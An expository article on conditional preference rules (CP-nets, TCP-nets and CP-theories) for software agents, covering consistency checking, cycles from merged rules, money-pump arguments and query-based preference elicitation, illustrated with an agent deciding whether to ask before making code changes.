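# Conditional preference rules for AI agents: eliciting them and checking that they are consistent

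## Conditional preference rules and what it means for them to be consistent

A conditional preference rule is a statement that, under some condition, one value of a feature is better than another, all else equal. For a software agent, meaning here a program that edits code on somebody's behalf, one such rule is "If the change is large, asking first is better than acting alone." Computer scientists have worked on formal languages for these rules since the 1990s, mostly so that recommender systems and other decision aids could choose well for people who had never given their preferences numerical values. Each rule is easy to state and agree with, but it is harder to tell whether a whole set is consistent, because rules that seem reasonable individually can together imply that an outcome is better than itself.

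Rules are useful because an agent's possible outcomes can be too numerous for anyone to rank by hand. Suppose a company describes what its agent might do by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the change was large, whether the agent asked first, and whether it ran every test. These combine into 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible outcomes. Spending ten seconds on each would take four months without sleep, and there are about 550 billion pairs to compare. A twenty-first feature would double the number of outcomes and roughly quadruple the number of pairs. People can instead give rules about the features, and a program can use those rules to work out which outcomes are better than others.

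### Variables, outcomes and rules

A *variable* is one feature of a situation, with a finite list of values. The running example has three variables: the scope of the change (small or large), the approach (the agent asks first or acts alone) and the tests (full or quick). An *outcome* is an assignment of one value to every variable, such as (large, act, quick). These three variables give eight outcomes.

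A *conditional preference rule* has a condition, a better value and a worse value. The rule about large changes looks like this in the usual notation:

large : ask > act

The condition comes before the colon, and a rule with no condition always applies. Each rule is read *all else equal* (the papers use the Latin *ceteris paribus*), so it compares only options that are otherwise alike. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) borrows an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife while they were shopping for a table that a round one is better than a square one. He meant that a round table is better than a square one of similar height, wood and price, not that any round table is better than any square one.

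So the agent's rule ranks exactly two pairs of outcomes. It puts (large, ask, full) above (large, act, full), and (large, ask, quick) above (large, act, quick). It does not compare (large, ask, quick) with (large, act, full), because those two also differ in their tests. An *improving flip* is a change to one variable's value that makes the outcome better under a rule, and this rule gives two of them. In the company's version with 20 variables, the same rule would give 262,144 improving flips, one for each setting of the 18 variables it doesn't mention.

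The all-else-equal reading of preferences is older than its use in computing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) traces the logical study of "better" to books by Sören Halldén (1957) and Georg Henrik von Wright (1963). Von Wright already used this reading in one of his principles, under which preferring p to q means preferring p to q both when some unrelated fact r holds and when it does not. In *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives* (1994), Doyle and Wellman explained why a planning program needs it. Decision theory assigns a desirability to each individual outcome, but general patterns of preference concern whole classes of outcomes, so a program needs a language that can refer to those classes directly.

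### Why designers wanted rules in place of numbers

The standard alternative is a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony (2006), in *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance*, object mainly that obtaining one takes time, effort and often a trained decision analyst. A visitor to a shopping site doesn't have the patience for this process or an analyst to help. Boutilier and colleagues add that some users also lack the ability to provide a utility function, and that a typical user may be able to do little more than rank fairly narrow sets of options.

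A simpler numerical method is to give each variable a weight and add up the scores, but this works only when the variables contribute independently. In the agent's case they don't, because asking first is better for large changes and a nuisance for small ones. A conditional rule can express this preference directly. A sum of separate scores for scope and approach cannot, because asking first would earn the same number of points whatever the scope, which would make it better for every change or for none.

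The argument is weaker on whether real users find the rules natural. Boutilier and colleagues call such statements "arguably quite natural" and cite a commercial shopping guide that asked customers for all-else-equal preferences, but only unconditional ones. The guide is evidence that somebody found the format usable, but hardly evidence that people answer conditional questions accurately.

### Dominance, the preference graph and consistency

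One rule ranks few pairs, but flips can follow one another. Add a second rule to the agent's set:

ask : quick > full

The reason for the second rule is that the long test run wastes time once a person has looked at the plan. From (large, act, full), the first rule allows a flip to (large, ask, full), and the second then allows a flip to (large, ask, quick). The last outcome is better than the first, although no single rule compares the two. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2008) defines one outcome as *dominating* another if a sequence of one or more improving flips leads from the second to the first.

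The *preference graph* has a node for each outcome and an arrow from one outcome to another wherever a rule directly ranks the second as better. One outcome dominates another exactly when a path of arrows leads to it from the other.

A set of rules is *consistent* if no outcome dominates itself, which means the preference graph contains no cycle. The rule about large changes is consistent on its own, since all its arrows run from acting alone to asking first. Many of the papers instead call a set of rules "satisfiable" if some ranking of all the outcomes agrees with every rule. The two definitions are equivalent. If the graph has no cycle, the outcomes can be ranked so that every arrow points from a lower outcome to a higher one. No such ranking exists for a graph with a cycle, because each outcome on the cycle would have to rank above itself.

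*Local consistency* is a weaker property, which requires only that the rules never rank the values of a single variable in a circle in any one situation. Suppose we add a deadline variable and a rule that acting alone is better than asking first if the deadline is near. For a change that is both large and urgent, the rules then rank asking above acting and acting above asking, so the set is locally inconsistent. It is also inconsistent in the stronger sense, because the agent could switch from one approach to the other and back, and the rules count each switch as an improvement.

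The converse fails, and Goldsmith and colleagues give a small example. Take two variables with two values each, written x or not-x and y or not-y, and four rules:

- x : y > not-y
- not-x : not-y > y
- y : not-x > x
- not-y : x > not-x

In any situation, each variable has exactly one better value, so the set of rules is locally consistent. Yet the flips form the cycle (x, y) → (not-x, y) → (not-x, not-y) → (x, not-y) → (x, y), which checking one variable at a time would never uncover.

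### CP-nets

*Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 1999) introduced conditional preference networks, or *CP-nets*, to organise such rules. For each variable, one first asks the user which other variables affect her preference over its values. These are the variable's parents. Then, for every combination of the parents' values, one asks her to order the variable's own values, and her answers form a conditional preference table. The *dependency graph* has the variables as its nodes and an arrow from each parent to its child. It is easy to confuse with the preference graph, which is exponentially larger because its nodes are outcomes.

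In naming the parents, the user commits herself to a claim of independence. Let z be an assignment to the parents, x₁ and x₂ two values of the variable, and y₁ and y₂ any two assignments to all the remaining variables. Then

x₁y₁z is at least as good as x₂y₁z if and only if x₁y₂z is at least as good as x₂y₂z.

Once the parents are fixed, nothing else can reverse her preference. If she forgets to list a parent, the table contains a claim she does not hold.

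A complete CP-net for the agent has five rules:

| Variable | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | none | small > large |
| Approach | small | act > ask |
| Approach | large | ask > act |
| Tests | act | full > quick |
| Tests | ask | quick > full |

The five rules allow twelve flips, and chains of these flips extend the order to 27 of the 28 pairs of outcomes. From worst to best, the order begins with (large, act, quick), (large, act, full) and (large, ask, full), and ends with (small, ask, quick), (small, act, quick) and (small, act, full). No chain of flips connects the two outcomes in between, (small, ask, full) and (large, ask, quick). A three-course dinner example in Boutilier and colleagues' 2004 paper has the same structure, with main course, soup and wine as the variables, and exactly two complete rankings fit its tables.

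The rules make scope outweigh approach although the user never stated that priority, a result the 2004 paper calls somewhat surprising. Compare (small, ask, quick), which breaks only the rule about approach, with (large, ask, quick), which breaks only the rule about scope. The second is worse because changing only its scope, from large to the preferred small, turns it into the first. In general, breaking a parent's rule is worse than breaking a child's. This priority has limits, however. In the one unranked pair, (small, ask, full) breaks two lower rules and (large, ask, quick) breaks only the highest one, and the tables do not determine which is worse.

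The size of a CP-net depends on how many parents each variable has. A variable with k two-valued parents needs 2^k rows, so 20 such variables with at most two parents each need at most 80 rows. A single variable that depended on all 19 others would need 524,288. In one worked application, thirteen rows cover preferences over 432 possible ways to display a six-part medical record on a screen. The choices include whether to show a scan whole, hide it or zoom in on a quarter of it.

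The definition allows variables to depend on each other. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who prefers meat if the wine is red and fish if it is white, and who prefers red wine if the food is meat and white if it is fish. The dependency graph has a cycle, because wine depends on food and food on wine, but the preferences are still consistent, with two equally defensible best meals. They also use a looser format, in which a condition may be any logical formula and the tables may have gaps or local conflicts. They call these rule sets generalized CP-nets and, as most papers do, reserve "CP-net" for tables that are complete and locally consistent. Rules collected piecemeal from several people will usually form a generalized CP-net.

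A CP-net cannot express every possible ranking, even when variables can depend on each other. Boutilier and colleagues mentioned in 1999 that a counting argument shows this, and three binary variables are enough to carry it out. Each variable's table gives one of two orders for each of the four settings of the other two variables, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible tables per variable and 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 CP-nets. The eight outcomes have 40,320 strict rankings. Every ranking agrees with one of these CP-nets, but there are almost ten times as many rankings as CP-nets, so most rankings share their CP-net with at least one other.

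### TCP-nets: adding relative importance

Suppose a user prefers full tests to quick ones and delivery today to delivery tomorrow, and neither preference depends on the other variable. Full tests with delivery today is the best outcome, and quick tests with delivery tomorrow is the worst. But if the full test suite runs all night, the agent has to choose between full tests with delivery tomorrow and quick tests with delivery today, and the two rules do not rank that pair.

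Brafman and Domshlak extended CP-nets to cover such cases in *Introducing Variable Importance Tradeoffs into CP-Nets* (2002), and published the full treatment with Shimony four years later. The extension, called a TCP-net (T for tradeoffs), adds statements such as "the tests matter more than the delivery date". Formally, X is more important than Y if, whenever x is a better value of X than x′ in some setting w of the other variables,

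(x, y, w) is better than (x′, y′, w) for all values y and y′ of Y.

If tests matter more than the delivery date, full tests tomorrow are better than quick tests today. Importance can also depend on the situation. For example, tests may matter more than the delivery date only when the code handles payments. The network uses one kind of arrow for dependence and another for fixed importance. Where importance varies, an undirected link joins the two variables, and a table shows which matters more in which circumstances. The table may not cover every circumstance. Brafman and colleagues give the example of a traveller flying from Israel to a conference, who compares a stopover with a seat class. On a daytime KLM flight, a stop in Amsterdam matters more to him than business class. On a daytime British Airways flight, business class matters more. For a KLM flight at night, he gives no priority.

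The definition is very strict because it places no limit on how much worse Y may become. If delivery has a third value, next month, then full tests next month are preferred to quick tests today. This rarely looks odd when variables have two values, but it does when they have more, as the paper acknowledges. The paper suggests merging the two variables into one whose values are pairs, and letting the user order the pairs. This gives her full control but makes the table longer.

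### CP-theories: rules that name what matters less

Wilson (2004), in *Extending CP-nets with stronger conditional preference statements*, moved importance into the rules themselves. A set of rules in his language is a *CP-theory*, and each rule has the form

condition : x > x′ [W]

where x and x′ are values of one variable X and W is a set of variables that matter less than X here. No variable may occur in two of the three places. The rule ranks one outcome above another when three things hold: both satisfy the condition, the first has x where the second has x′, and the two agree on every variable outside X and W. On the variables in W they may differ in any way at all.

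Take the agent's rule with the tests as the less important variable:

large : ask > act [tests]

Rauer, Basu and Honavar (2025), in *Checking Consistency of CP-Theory Preferences in Polynomial Time*, have a rule of the same shape among their worked examples. With three two-valued variables it ranks four pairs:

| Worse outcome | Better outcome | Ranked without "[tests]" too? |
|---|---|---|
| (large, act, full) | (large, ask, full) | yes |
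| (large, act, quick) | (large, ask, quick) | yes |
| (large, act, quick) | (large, ask, full) | no |
| (large, act, full) | (large, ask, quick) | no |

The last row shows the rule's value, since even an agent that would have run the full tests without asking does better to ask and run the quick ones. The rule does not cover small changes. The last two rows each change two variables in a single step, so a chain of improvements in a CP-theory can include these double changes as well as ordinary flips. The definitions of dominance and consistency stay the same.

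For two-valued variables, each name added inside the brackets doubles the number of pairs that the rule ranks. In the 20-variable case, the plain rule ranks 262,144 pairs. With all 18 unmentioned variables in the brackets, it ranks about 69 billion, an eighth of all pairs. Such a rule ranks outcomes as a dictionary ranks words, where the first letter decides and later letters count only in a tie. Wilson notes in *Computational techniques for a simple theory of conditional preferences* (2011) that his language can express these lexicographic preferences, and that both CP-nets and TCP-nets translate into it. An ordinary CP-net rule has empty brackets. To translate "X is more important than Y" from a TCP-net, one writes Y in the brackets of every rule about X.

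CP-theories can also express preferences that TCP-nets cannot. Suppose that asking outweighs the tests and also outweighs the delivery date. In a TCP-net, those two statements do not settle whether asking outweighs both together. Switching from acting alone to asking can justify a worse result on one of them, but the agent can make that switch only once, so nothing justifies a worse result on the other. The CP-theory rule "ask > act [tests, delivery]" ranks asking above acting alone even if both get worse. Brafman and colleagues deliberately left such statements out of TCP-nets because they doubted that users would find it natural to describe importance among more than two variables.

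### What the rules leave open

A consistent set of rules can leave two outcomes unordered. According to Boutilier and colleagues, this means that some of the rankings that agree with all the rules put the first outcome higher and others put the second higher. The agent's small CP-net left one pair in 28 unordered, which is unusually few. When no variable depends on any other, one outcome dominates another only if it is at least as good on every variable and better on at least one. With 20 independent two-valued variables, that is true of about six pairs in a thousand. All the other pairs involve tradeoffs between variables, and plain rules leave them unordered.

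"Unranked" is different from "equally good", and treating unranked options as tied can make consistent rules inconsistent. Suppose the agent's owner has no view on whether small changes are better than large ones, and a designer records this as indifference while keeping the two rules about approach. Then (small, act) is better than (small, ask), which is as good as (large, ask), which is better than (large, act), which is as good as (small, act). This makes (small, act) better than itself, even though the two rules about approach are consistent without the tie.

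The rules also don't express how strong a preference is. A user can state that avoiding data loss is better than losing data, or that it outweighs any delay, but not that it is worth a week's delay and no more, unless they merge the variables and order the pairs by hand. The CP-net papers also cover only single decisions whose results are certain. Even a perfect ranking of every outcome would not help an agent choose between a certain delay and a 1% chance of losing data, because a ranking doesn't show how large a risk is worth taking.

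### P, NP, coNP and PSPACE

Several later results use standard complexity classes to describe how hard it is to answer questions about a set of rules. A decision problem is a yes-or-no question asked of inputs of any length, such as "is this set of rules consistent?". The class P contains the problems that a program can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the length of the input, such as its square or cube. A problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" has one. Checking local consistency is in coNP, for example, because a single situation in which the rules rank a variable's values in a circle proves that the answer is "no". PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It includes the other three classes, and most researchers believe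 that it is strictly larger, though nobody has proved this. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, so a fast method for one complete problem would give a fast method for the whole class. Goldsmith and colleagues show that deciding whether a set of rules forms complete, locally consistent tables is coNP-complete, and that deciding full consistency is PSPACE-complete. These worst-case results describe how the effort grows on the hardest inputs of each length, so a particular set of thirty rules written for an agent may still be quick to check.

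## How sensible rules come to contradict one another

Suppose a team writes rules for a software agent that makes two choices each time it works: whether its change is small or large, and whether it asks a person first or acts alone. The team is fictional and serves only as an illustration. It adopts four rules, each for an ordinary reason:

| Rule | Reason | Improving flip |
|---|---|---|
| large : ask > act | a large change can break a lot | (large, act) → (large, ask) |
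| ask : small > large | reviewers are busy | (large, ask) → (small, ask) |
| small : act > ask | a small change isn't worth an interruption | (small, ask) → (small, act) |
| act : large > small | the agent gets more done and interrupts nobody | (small, act) → (large, act) |

The four flips form a cycle. An agent about to make a large change alone does better to ask. If it is asking, it does better to keep the change small. A small change isn't worth asking about, so it does better to act alone. But an agent acting alone does better to make a large change, which leads back to (large, act). Together, the rules imply that (large, act) is better than itself.

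No two of these rules contradict each other, because each ranks a different pair of outcomes. If the team deletes any one rule, the other three rank all four outcomes from worst to best without contradiction, so the rules don't show which one is the mistake. Adding detail to the outcomes doesn't remove the contradiction either. In the company's version with 20 variables, the same four rules would create a separate cycle for every setting of the other 18. The example is the two-variable cycle from Goldsmith and colleagues, with "large" for x and "ask" for y.

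Now suppose the team reverses the two rules about scope:

- ask : large > small, because one conversation can cover a lot of work
- act : small > large, because an unreviewed mistake then stays small

The circle disappears. Flips lead from each of (large, act) and (small, ask) to both (large, ask) and (small, act), and no flip leads away from either of the last two. The set is consistent and has two best outcomes, in which the agent either asks about a large change or makes a small one without asking.

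The dependency graph is the same in both versions, with one arrow from scope to approach and another back, so circular dependence between variables need not produce a circle of outcomes. The tables for two variables with two values each can be filled in 16 ways. In four of these, each variable depends on the other, and only two of those four are inconsistent.

The consistent version has the same structure as the preferences of the diner who wants red wine with meat and white wine with fish. Goldsmith and colleagues point out that no CP-net with an acyclic dependency graph produces these preferences. A designer who banned circular dependence would therefore exclude some coherent preferences along with the contradictory ones.

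It is less clear how often people need circular dependence. Boutilier and colleagues reported in 2004 that in several domains they had trouble inventing cyclic networks that seemed reasonable, because a cycle implies that all its variables are equally important. They do mention a natural case, a web page where the best way to show each item depends on how its neighbours appear. But their experience seems to come mostly from one author designing a whole network, while a team that adds rules one at a time may never look at the dependency graph.

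They also suggest avoiding such cycles by merging the variables involved. Scope and approach would become a single variable with four values, which somebody would have to rank. This would rule out the ask-or-act cycle, because one of the four values would have to come first. The drawback is larger tables, and sometimes a less natural description of what the person wants.

Ties can also create a circle of preferences, as in the earlier case where the owner had no view about scope but wanted the agent to ask about large changes and not small ones. Boutilier and colleagues suspect that somebody who declares such a tie really wants one variable to match the other. If so, the consistent version above, which has two best outcomes, expresses the wish correctly. According to the paper, a tie between two values is safe if the preferences over every variable that depends on them are the same under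 both.

### Different conditions that hold at once

In the ask-or-act cycle, each variable has one better value in every situation. A simpler kind of contradiction arises when two rules rank the same variable in opposite ways under conditions that can hold together. Rauer and colleagues give this pair in their 2025 paper:

- b₁ : a₁ > a₂
- c₁ : a₂ > a₁ [B]

Each rule is harmless when only its own condition holds. When b₁ and c₁ both hold, the rules imply that a₁ is better than a₂ and that a₂ is better than a₁. The earlier pair of rules about large changes and near deadlines has the same fault. The mistake is easy to make because whoever writes the deadline rule is probably picturing a small, urgent fix, while whoever writes the rule about large changes is picturing an ordinary week.

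Rauer and colleagues call the absence of such clashes intravariable consistency, another name for local consistency. The ask-or-act rules lack what they call intervariable consistency. Intravariable clashes always produce a cycle, as the deadline rules did. Goldsmith and colleagues prove this using the fact that a rule's condition never mentions the variable the rule ranks. Both rules' conditions therefore still hold after the first flip, so the agent can flip straight back.

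Approach depends on scope and on the deadline, neither of which depends on anything, so the dependency graph has no cycle that would reveal the contradiction. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (Domshlak, Rossi and colleagues, 2003) makes the same point about two rules whose conditions overlap.

Adding a more specific rule doesn't fix the overlap. Suppose the team adds "large and near deadline : ask > act". In these languages every rule applies wherever its condition holds, so the specific rule doesn't override the general ones as it would in many bodies of rules. It only repeats a flip that the existing rules already allowed, and the deadline rule still allows the opposite one. The team has to narrow a condition instead, for example by restricting the deadline rule to small changes.

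### Importance statements that outrank each other

Statements about importance can contradict each other even when everybody agrees on which value of each variable is better. Suppose the security lead and the quality lead both want the agent to ask first and to run the full tests. They differ about which matters more:

- ask > act [tests]
- full > quick [approach]

An agent might ask for approval and run quick tests, or act alone and run full tests. The security lead's rule ranks the first option higher because asking outweighs any loss in testing. The quality lead's rule ranks the second higher because full testing outweighs any loss from not asking. Together, the rules rank each option above the other, which is a cycle, even though the set of rules is locally consistent.

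The circle can also run through three statements, no two of which conflict. Suppose the team says that asking outweighs the tests, that the tests outweigh the delivery date, and that the delivery date outweighs asking. Everyone prefers asking, full tests and delivery today. Start with an agent that acts alone, runs the full tests and delivers tomorrow:

1. Asking outweighs the tests, so asking with quick tests and delivery tomorrow is better.
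2. The delivery date outweighs asking, so acting alone with quick tests and delivery today is better still.
3. The tests outweigh the delivery date, so acting alone with full tests and delivery tomorrow is better again.

The last outcome is the one the agent started with. Three departments could easily produce this set if each stated one priority, and comparing the statements two at a time would not reveal the problem.

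Two variables can each outrank the other without contradiction if they do so in different circumstances. In an example adapted from Rauer and colleagues, asking outweighs the tests for large changes, and the tests outweigh asking for small ones. Each rule compares only outcomes with the same size of change, so no chain of improvements can use both. A theorem in *Introducing Variable Importance Tradeoffs into CP-Nets* covers such cases with a separate check for cycles in each circumstance.

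Importance statements also multiply contradictions that already exist. Rauer, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Eliminating Inconsistencies among CP-Theory Qualitative Preferences*, give an example with two two-valued variables, X and Y. Its five statements, some of which directly oppose each other, produce eight cycles among only four outcomes. One statement ranks y₁ above y₂ and names X as less important, written "[X]". This lets both variables change in one step, which creates more cycles. Without the "[X]", the same five statements would produce four cycles.

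### Merging the rules of several people

Even if each person's rules are consistent, the combined set may not be. The 2026 paper by Rauer and colleagues begins with a decision about where to build an airport. Business travellers prefer a site near the city centre because it is easy to reach, and residents prefer one far away because of the noise. If both preferences go into one set, each site is better than the other.

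The paper notes that, in practice, such preferences may also depend on factors like land costs or affordable public transport. These conditions can make a contradiction harder to notice. If travellers care about distance only when there is no affordable train, the merged rules contradict each other only for plans without one.

A majority vote on each rule can fail more subtly. Near the end of the paper, Rauer and colleagues describe four CP-nets, each of which agrees with three of these four rules:

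- x₁ : y₁ > y₂
- y₁ : x₂ > x₁
- x₂ : y₂ > y₁
- y₂ : x₁ > x₂

These are the ask-or-act rules under other names, with x₁ for "large" and y₁ for "ask". Suppose four engineers each reject a different rule and hold its opposite. Each of them then has a complete and consistent ranking:

| Rule the engineer rejects | Ranking, from worst to best |
|---|---|
| act : large > small | (large, act), (large, ask), (small, ask), (small, act) |
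| large : ask > act | (large, ask), (small, ask), (small, act), (large, act) |
| ask : small > large | (small, ask), (small, act), (large, act), (large, ask) |
| small : act > ask | (small, act), (large, act), (large, ask), (small, ask) |

Every rule passes by three votes to one, and the four together form the circle. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, in which majorities of sensible voters rank the candidates in a circle. One established way to combine CP-nets is to find the single network that differs least from the individual ones. Here, that network consists of exactly these four rules. Another approach is to leave the rules unmerged and have the people vote whenever the agent must compare two outcomes. This doesn't require a consistent merged set, but the four engineers' votes would produce the same circle.

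Rauer and colleagues also tested merging at larger sizes. They randomly generated consistent CP-nets with three to nine variables and combined them three at a time. All 21 combined sets were inconsistent, including the smallest, which had about 20 rules. This doesn't show how often real teams contradict themselves, because three random orders of two values all agree only a quarter of the time, and colleagues who share a job presumably agree more often. But real teams would have to agree on a great many rules to avoid every clash.

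One person's rules can also contradict one another. She can make a mistake or change her mind while answering a long series of questions, and a single wrong answer may be enough to complete a cycle of preferences.

### What a cycle does to the agent's choices

Each outcome on a cycle is dominated by the next. An agent that looked for its best option by repeatedly moving to a better one would therefore circle through the four ask-or-act outcomes forever, and an agent that searched for an undominated outcome would find none.

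A cycle does less harm when a good option lies outside it. Suppose the agent can also post a draft for someone else to apply later. The team prefers a draft to either asking or acting alone, and prefers small drafts to large ones. A small draft is then undominated, and an agent that picks it never has to deal with the cycle among the other options. Domshlak and colleagues argue that a program can often ignore cycles as long as some undominated outcome remains. (They call a set of rules with an undominated outcome "satisfiable", a word that Boutilier and colleagues use for a consistent set.) But if the company later switches drafts off, the agent is left with four outcomes and no best one, even though nobody has changed the rules about them.

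Comparisons inside a cycle also become useless, because each outcome on it dominates every other. Suppose the agent makes a large change without asking. The team can object that its first rule ranks asking higher for large changes. But the other three rules lead from (large, ask) to (small, ask), then to (small, act), and then to (large, act), so they support acting without asking equally well. Because the rules can be used to justify or condemn whichever option the agent took, they no longer safeguard against large unreviewed changes.

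How many outcomes an inconsistency affects depends on how preference is defined. Boutilier and colleagues count one outcome as preferred to another if every ranking that agrees with the rules puts it higher. No ranking agrees with an inconsistent set of rules, so this condition holds trivially for every pair of outcomes, including those far from any cycle. If preference is defined by chains of flips instead, an outcome that is not on a cycle is never preferred to itself, which makes this definition safer for a program that has to work with faulty rules.

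### The money pump

Philosophers also object to cyclic preferences because somebody could exploit them. Gustafsson (2022) opens *Money-Pump Arguments* with a story about an academic who has three possible contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. When two salaries are close, he prefers the grander title, so he ranks full above associate and associate above assistant. But he ranks assistant above full because the difference in pay is larger. He starts with the full professorship, and the dean charges him $20 to swap it for the assistant post, another $20 to swap that for the associate post, and $20 more to swap back to the full professorship. He has then paid $60 for the contract he already had, and the dean can repeat the swaps.

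The money-pump argument concludes that cyclic preferences are irrational because they can lead someone to pay knowingly for what they could have kept for free. It assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another would pay at least a small amount to get the thing they prefer. Plain conditional rules don't meet this assumption, because a fee is one more variable and an all-else-equal rule compares only outcomes with the same fee. If the only rule about fees is that lower ones are better, no chain of improving flips raises the fee, so the agent never has grounds to pay for a swap. But with an importance statement such as "act : large > small [fee]", the agent would count a paid swap from small to large as an improvement however high the fee was.

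The main reply to the money pump is that a person with foresight would avoid it. Suppose the academic knows all three offers in advance and, as in Gustafsson's formal version, only the last swap costs money. He reasons backwards from that swap. If he held the associate post, he would pay to return to the full professorship, so accepting the second swap would leave him with a full professorship minus the fee. He prefers the assistant post to that, so he accepts the first swap and refuses the second, and the dean earns nothing.

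Rabinowicz had already looked for a pump that survives this reply. *Money pump with foresight* (2000) describes one that depends on a persistent exploiter, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, returned to the problem. Gustafsson's book uses a version called the Upfront Money Pump. This time the dean begins by asking for a fee to leave the full professorship alone. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer to exchange it for the associate post, and if he refuses that too, for the assistant post. The academic works backwards again:

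- At the last offer, he would take the assistant post, because he prefers it to the full professorship.
- So refusing the associate post would leave him with the assistant post, and he would take the associate post.
- So refusing to pay would leave him with the associate post. He prefers the full professorship even after the fee, and he pays.

The academic pays here because he looks ahead. The Upfront Money Pump also avoids an objection to some other pumps, that they require him to trust his later judgment even after he has made an irrational choice, because each choice that the reasoning recommends would end the trading at once. The same scheme works on cycles of any length, including the four ask-or-act outcomes if the agent is willing to pay for improvements.

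Another way to resist is to adopt a plan of refusing every offer and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes six versions and rejects them all. If the academic still prefers the assistant post when the last offer comes, sticking to the plan means choosing against his preference. If adopting the plan changes what he prefers, he has escaped only by giving up the cyclic preferences, which supports the claim that something was wrong with them. A programmer could make an agent refuse all trades, but the refusal would come from the extra code, and the preference rules would still contradict one another.

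Gustafsson thinks an agent's rationality shouldn't depend on the luck of never meeting someone who would exploit its preferences. He doesn't claim that such exploiters are common or that cyclic preferences usually cost money. For an agent that edits code and never trades, the practical dangers of cyclic preferences are more ordinary. The agent may have no best option, and it may be able to cite a rule to justify whatever it does.

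## Eliciting conditional preferences from people

To build a person's CP-net, a program has to find each variable's parents and then ask for the person's preference in every row of the tables. Once the parents are known, the second task is manageable if each variable has few of them. With at most three two-valued parents each, 20 variables need at most 20 × 2^3 = 160 rows, and a person who answered one every ten seconds would finish in under half an hour. A single variable with ten such parents would need 1,024 rows, which would take nearly three hours.

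Finding the parents is harder. One variable among 20 has 1,160 possible sets of at most three parents, and the possibilities multiply across variables. According to a tutorial by Allen, Goldsmith and Rossi at the 2016 AAAI conference, there are 12 acyclic CP-nets for two binary variables, 488 for three, 481,776 for four and about 158 billion for five. The original proposal was to ask the person to name the parents, but she may forget one. Researchers therefore looked for simpler questions from which a program could work out the parents.

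### Comparisons and counterexamples

*Learning Conditional Preference Networks* (Koriche and Zanuttini, 2010) studied two kinds of question. A *comparison question* (the papers say "membership query") names two outcomes and asks whether the person prefers the first to the second. Usually the two differ in a single variable. For example, the question might be whether, on a large change with full tests either way, the person would rather the agent asked first than acted alone. The pairs are kept this close partly because people can meaningfully compare options only if they differ in very few ways. Also, one rule of an acyclic CP-net is enough to rank such a pair, whereas a program may need a long search to compare two outcomes that differ widely.

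In a *counterexample question* ("equivalence query"), the person sees a complete set of rules and says whether it is right. If it isn't, she names a pair of outcomes for which the rules don't match her preference.

Koriche and Zanuttini proved that if a program asks only counterexample questions, the number it needs can outgrow every polynomial, even for acyclic CP-nets. This is because a truthful person may give unhelpful counterexamples. Suppose 1,023 yes-or-no flags describe a change, and the owner wants the agent to ask first only if ten particular flags are all set. There are about 3 × 10^23 possible sets of ten. The program first proposes that the agent should always act alone, and the owner replies with a change that has every flag set, which rules out none of these sets. The program then guesses ten flags, and she replies with a change that has exactly those ten set. She would rather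 the agent acted alone on that change, so her reply rules out only the set the program guessed.

Comparison questions solve the problem because the program chooses the pair. Suppose it knows two situations in which she has opposite preferences over the same variable. It can find a parent of that variable as follows:

1. List the other variables whose values differ between the two situations.
2. Start from the first situation, change half of the listed variables to their values in the second, and ask again.
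3. If her preference has reversed, a parent is among the variables just changed. If it hasn't, a parent is among the rest.
4. Repeat with that half until one variable is left.

Sixteen suspects take four questions, and a thousand take ten.

Koriche and Zanuttini illustrate the full method with a fictional robot that lays out evening clothes for its owner, Susan. One evening it chooses a black jacket, black trousers and a white shirt, and she changes the shirt for a red one. The robot records that she prefers red shirts to white. Another evening the only clean trousers are white, so it lays them out with the black jacket and a red shirt, and she changes to the white shirt. The robot has now seen her make opposite choices in two situations. The next morning it asks her two comparison questions and identifies the trousers as a parent of the shirt, meaning that her preferred shirt color depends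 on the color of the trousers.

Each counterexample leads the program to a missing rule or a missing parent. If the correct network has r rules and e arrows among n variables, the method needs at most r + e + 1 counterexample questions and e × ⌈log₂ n⌉ comparisons, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For example, Susan always prefers a black jacket and black trousers, and she wants a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match and a white one if they don't. Her preferences take six rules and two arrows among six variables, so nine counterexample questions and six comparisons suffice. Irrelevant variables add few comparisons, because the bound depends only on the logarithm of the total number of variables.

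Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, doubt that people can answer counterexample questions, because they think it unreasonable to expect a shopper to understand and verify a whole set of rules about her own preferences. In the only practical uses they know of, another program does the checking.

Susan never reads the rules, however. When she changes her shirt, the robot treats the change as a counterexample to its rules. An agent that edits code could learn the same way when its owner undoes a change. But corrections cover only situations that have come up. A month without complaints doesn't show that the owner accepts the agent's rule about deleting a database if the agent has never had a chance to delete one.

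### Learning from comparisons alone

Alanazi and colleagues proved that a program can learn an acyclic CP-net exactly without counterexample questions if it knows a limit on the number of parents each variable can have. Their method is simplest when each variable has two values and at most one parent. For each variable, the program asks which of the two values is preferred, first with all the other variables at their first values and then with all of them at their second. If the variable has a parent, the answers differ because the parent's value has changed, and the program finds the parent by repeatedly halving the list of candidates. If the answers agree, the variable has no parent.

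This method takes at most 2n + e log₂ n comparisons, where n is the number of variables and e is the number of searches. With 20 variables, it needs 40 initial questions and up to 19 searches of at most five questions each, for a maximum of 135 questions. At ten seconds each, these would take a little over 22 minutes. Asking about every pair of outcomes that differ in one variable would take 20 × 2^19 = 10,485,760 questions.

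The program has to try more situations when a variable can have more parents, but it does not have to try all of them. Suppose a variable has at most two parents among three others, each with value 0 or 1. The three have eight possible settings, but the program needs to try only 000, 101, 011 and 110, because any two positions in this list show all four combinations of values. If the maximum number of parents is fixed, the number of questions grows roughly as n log n, where n is the number of variables.

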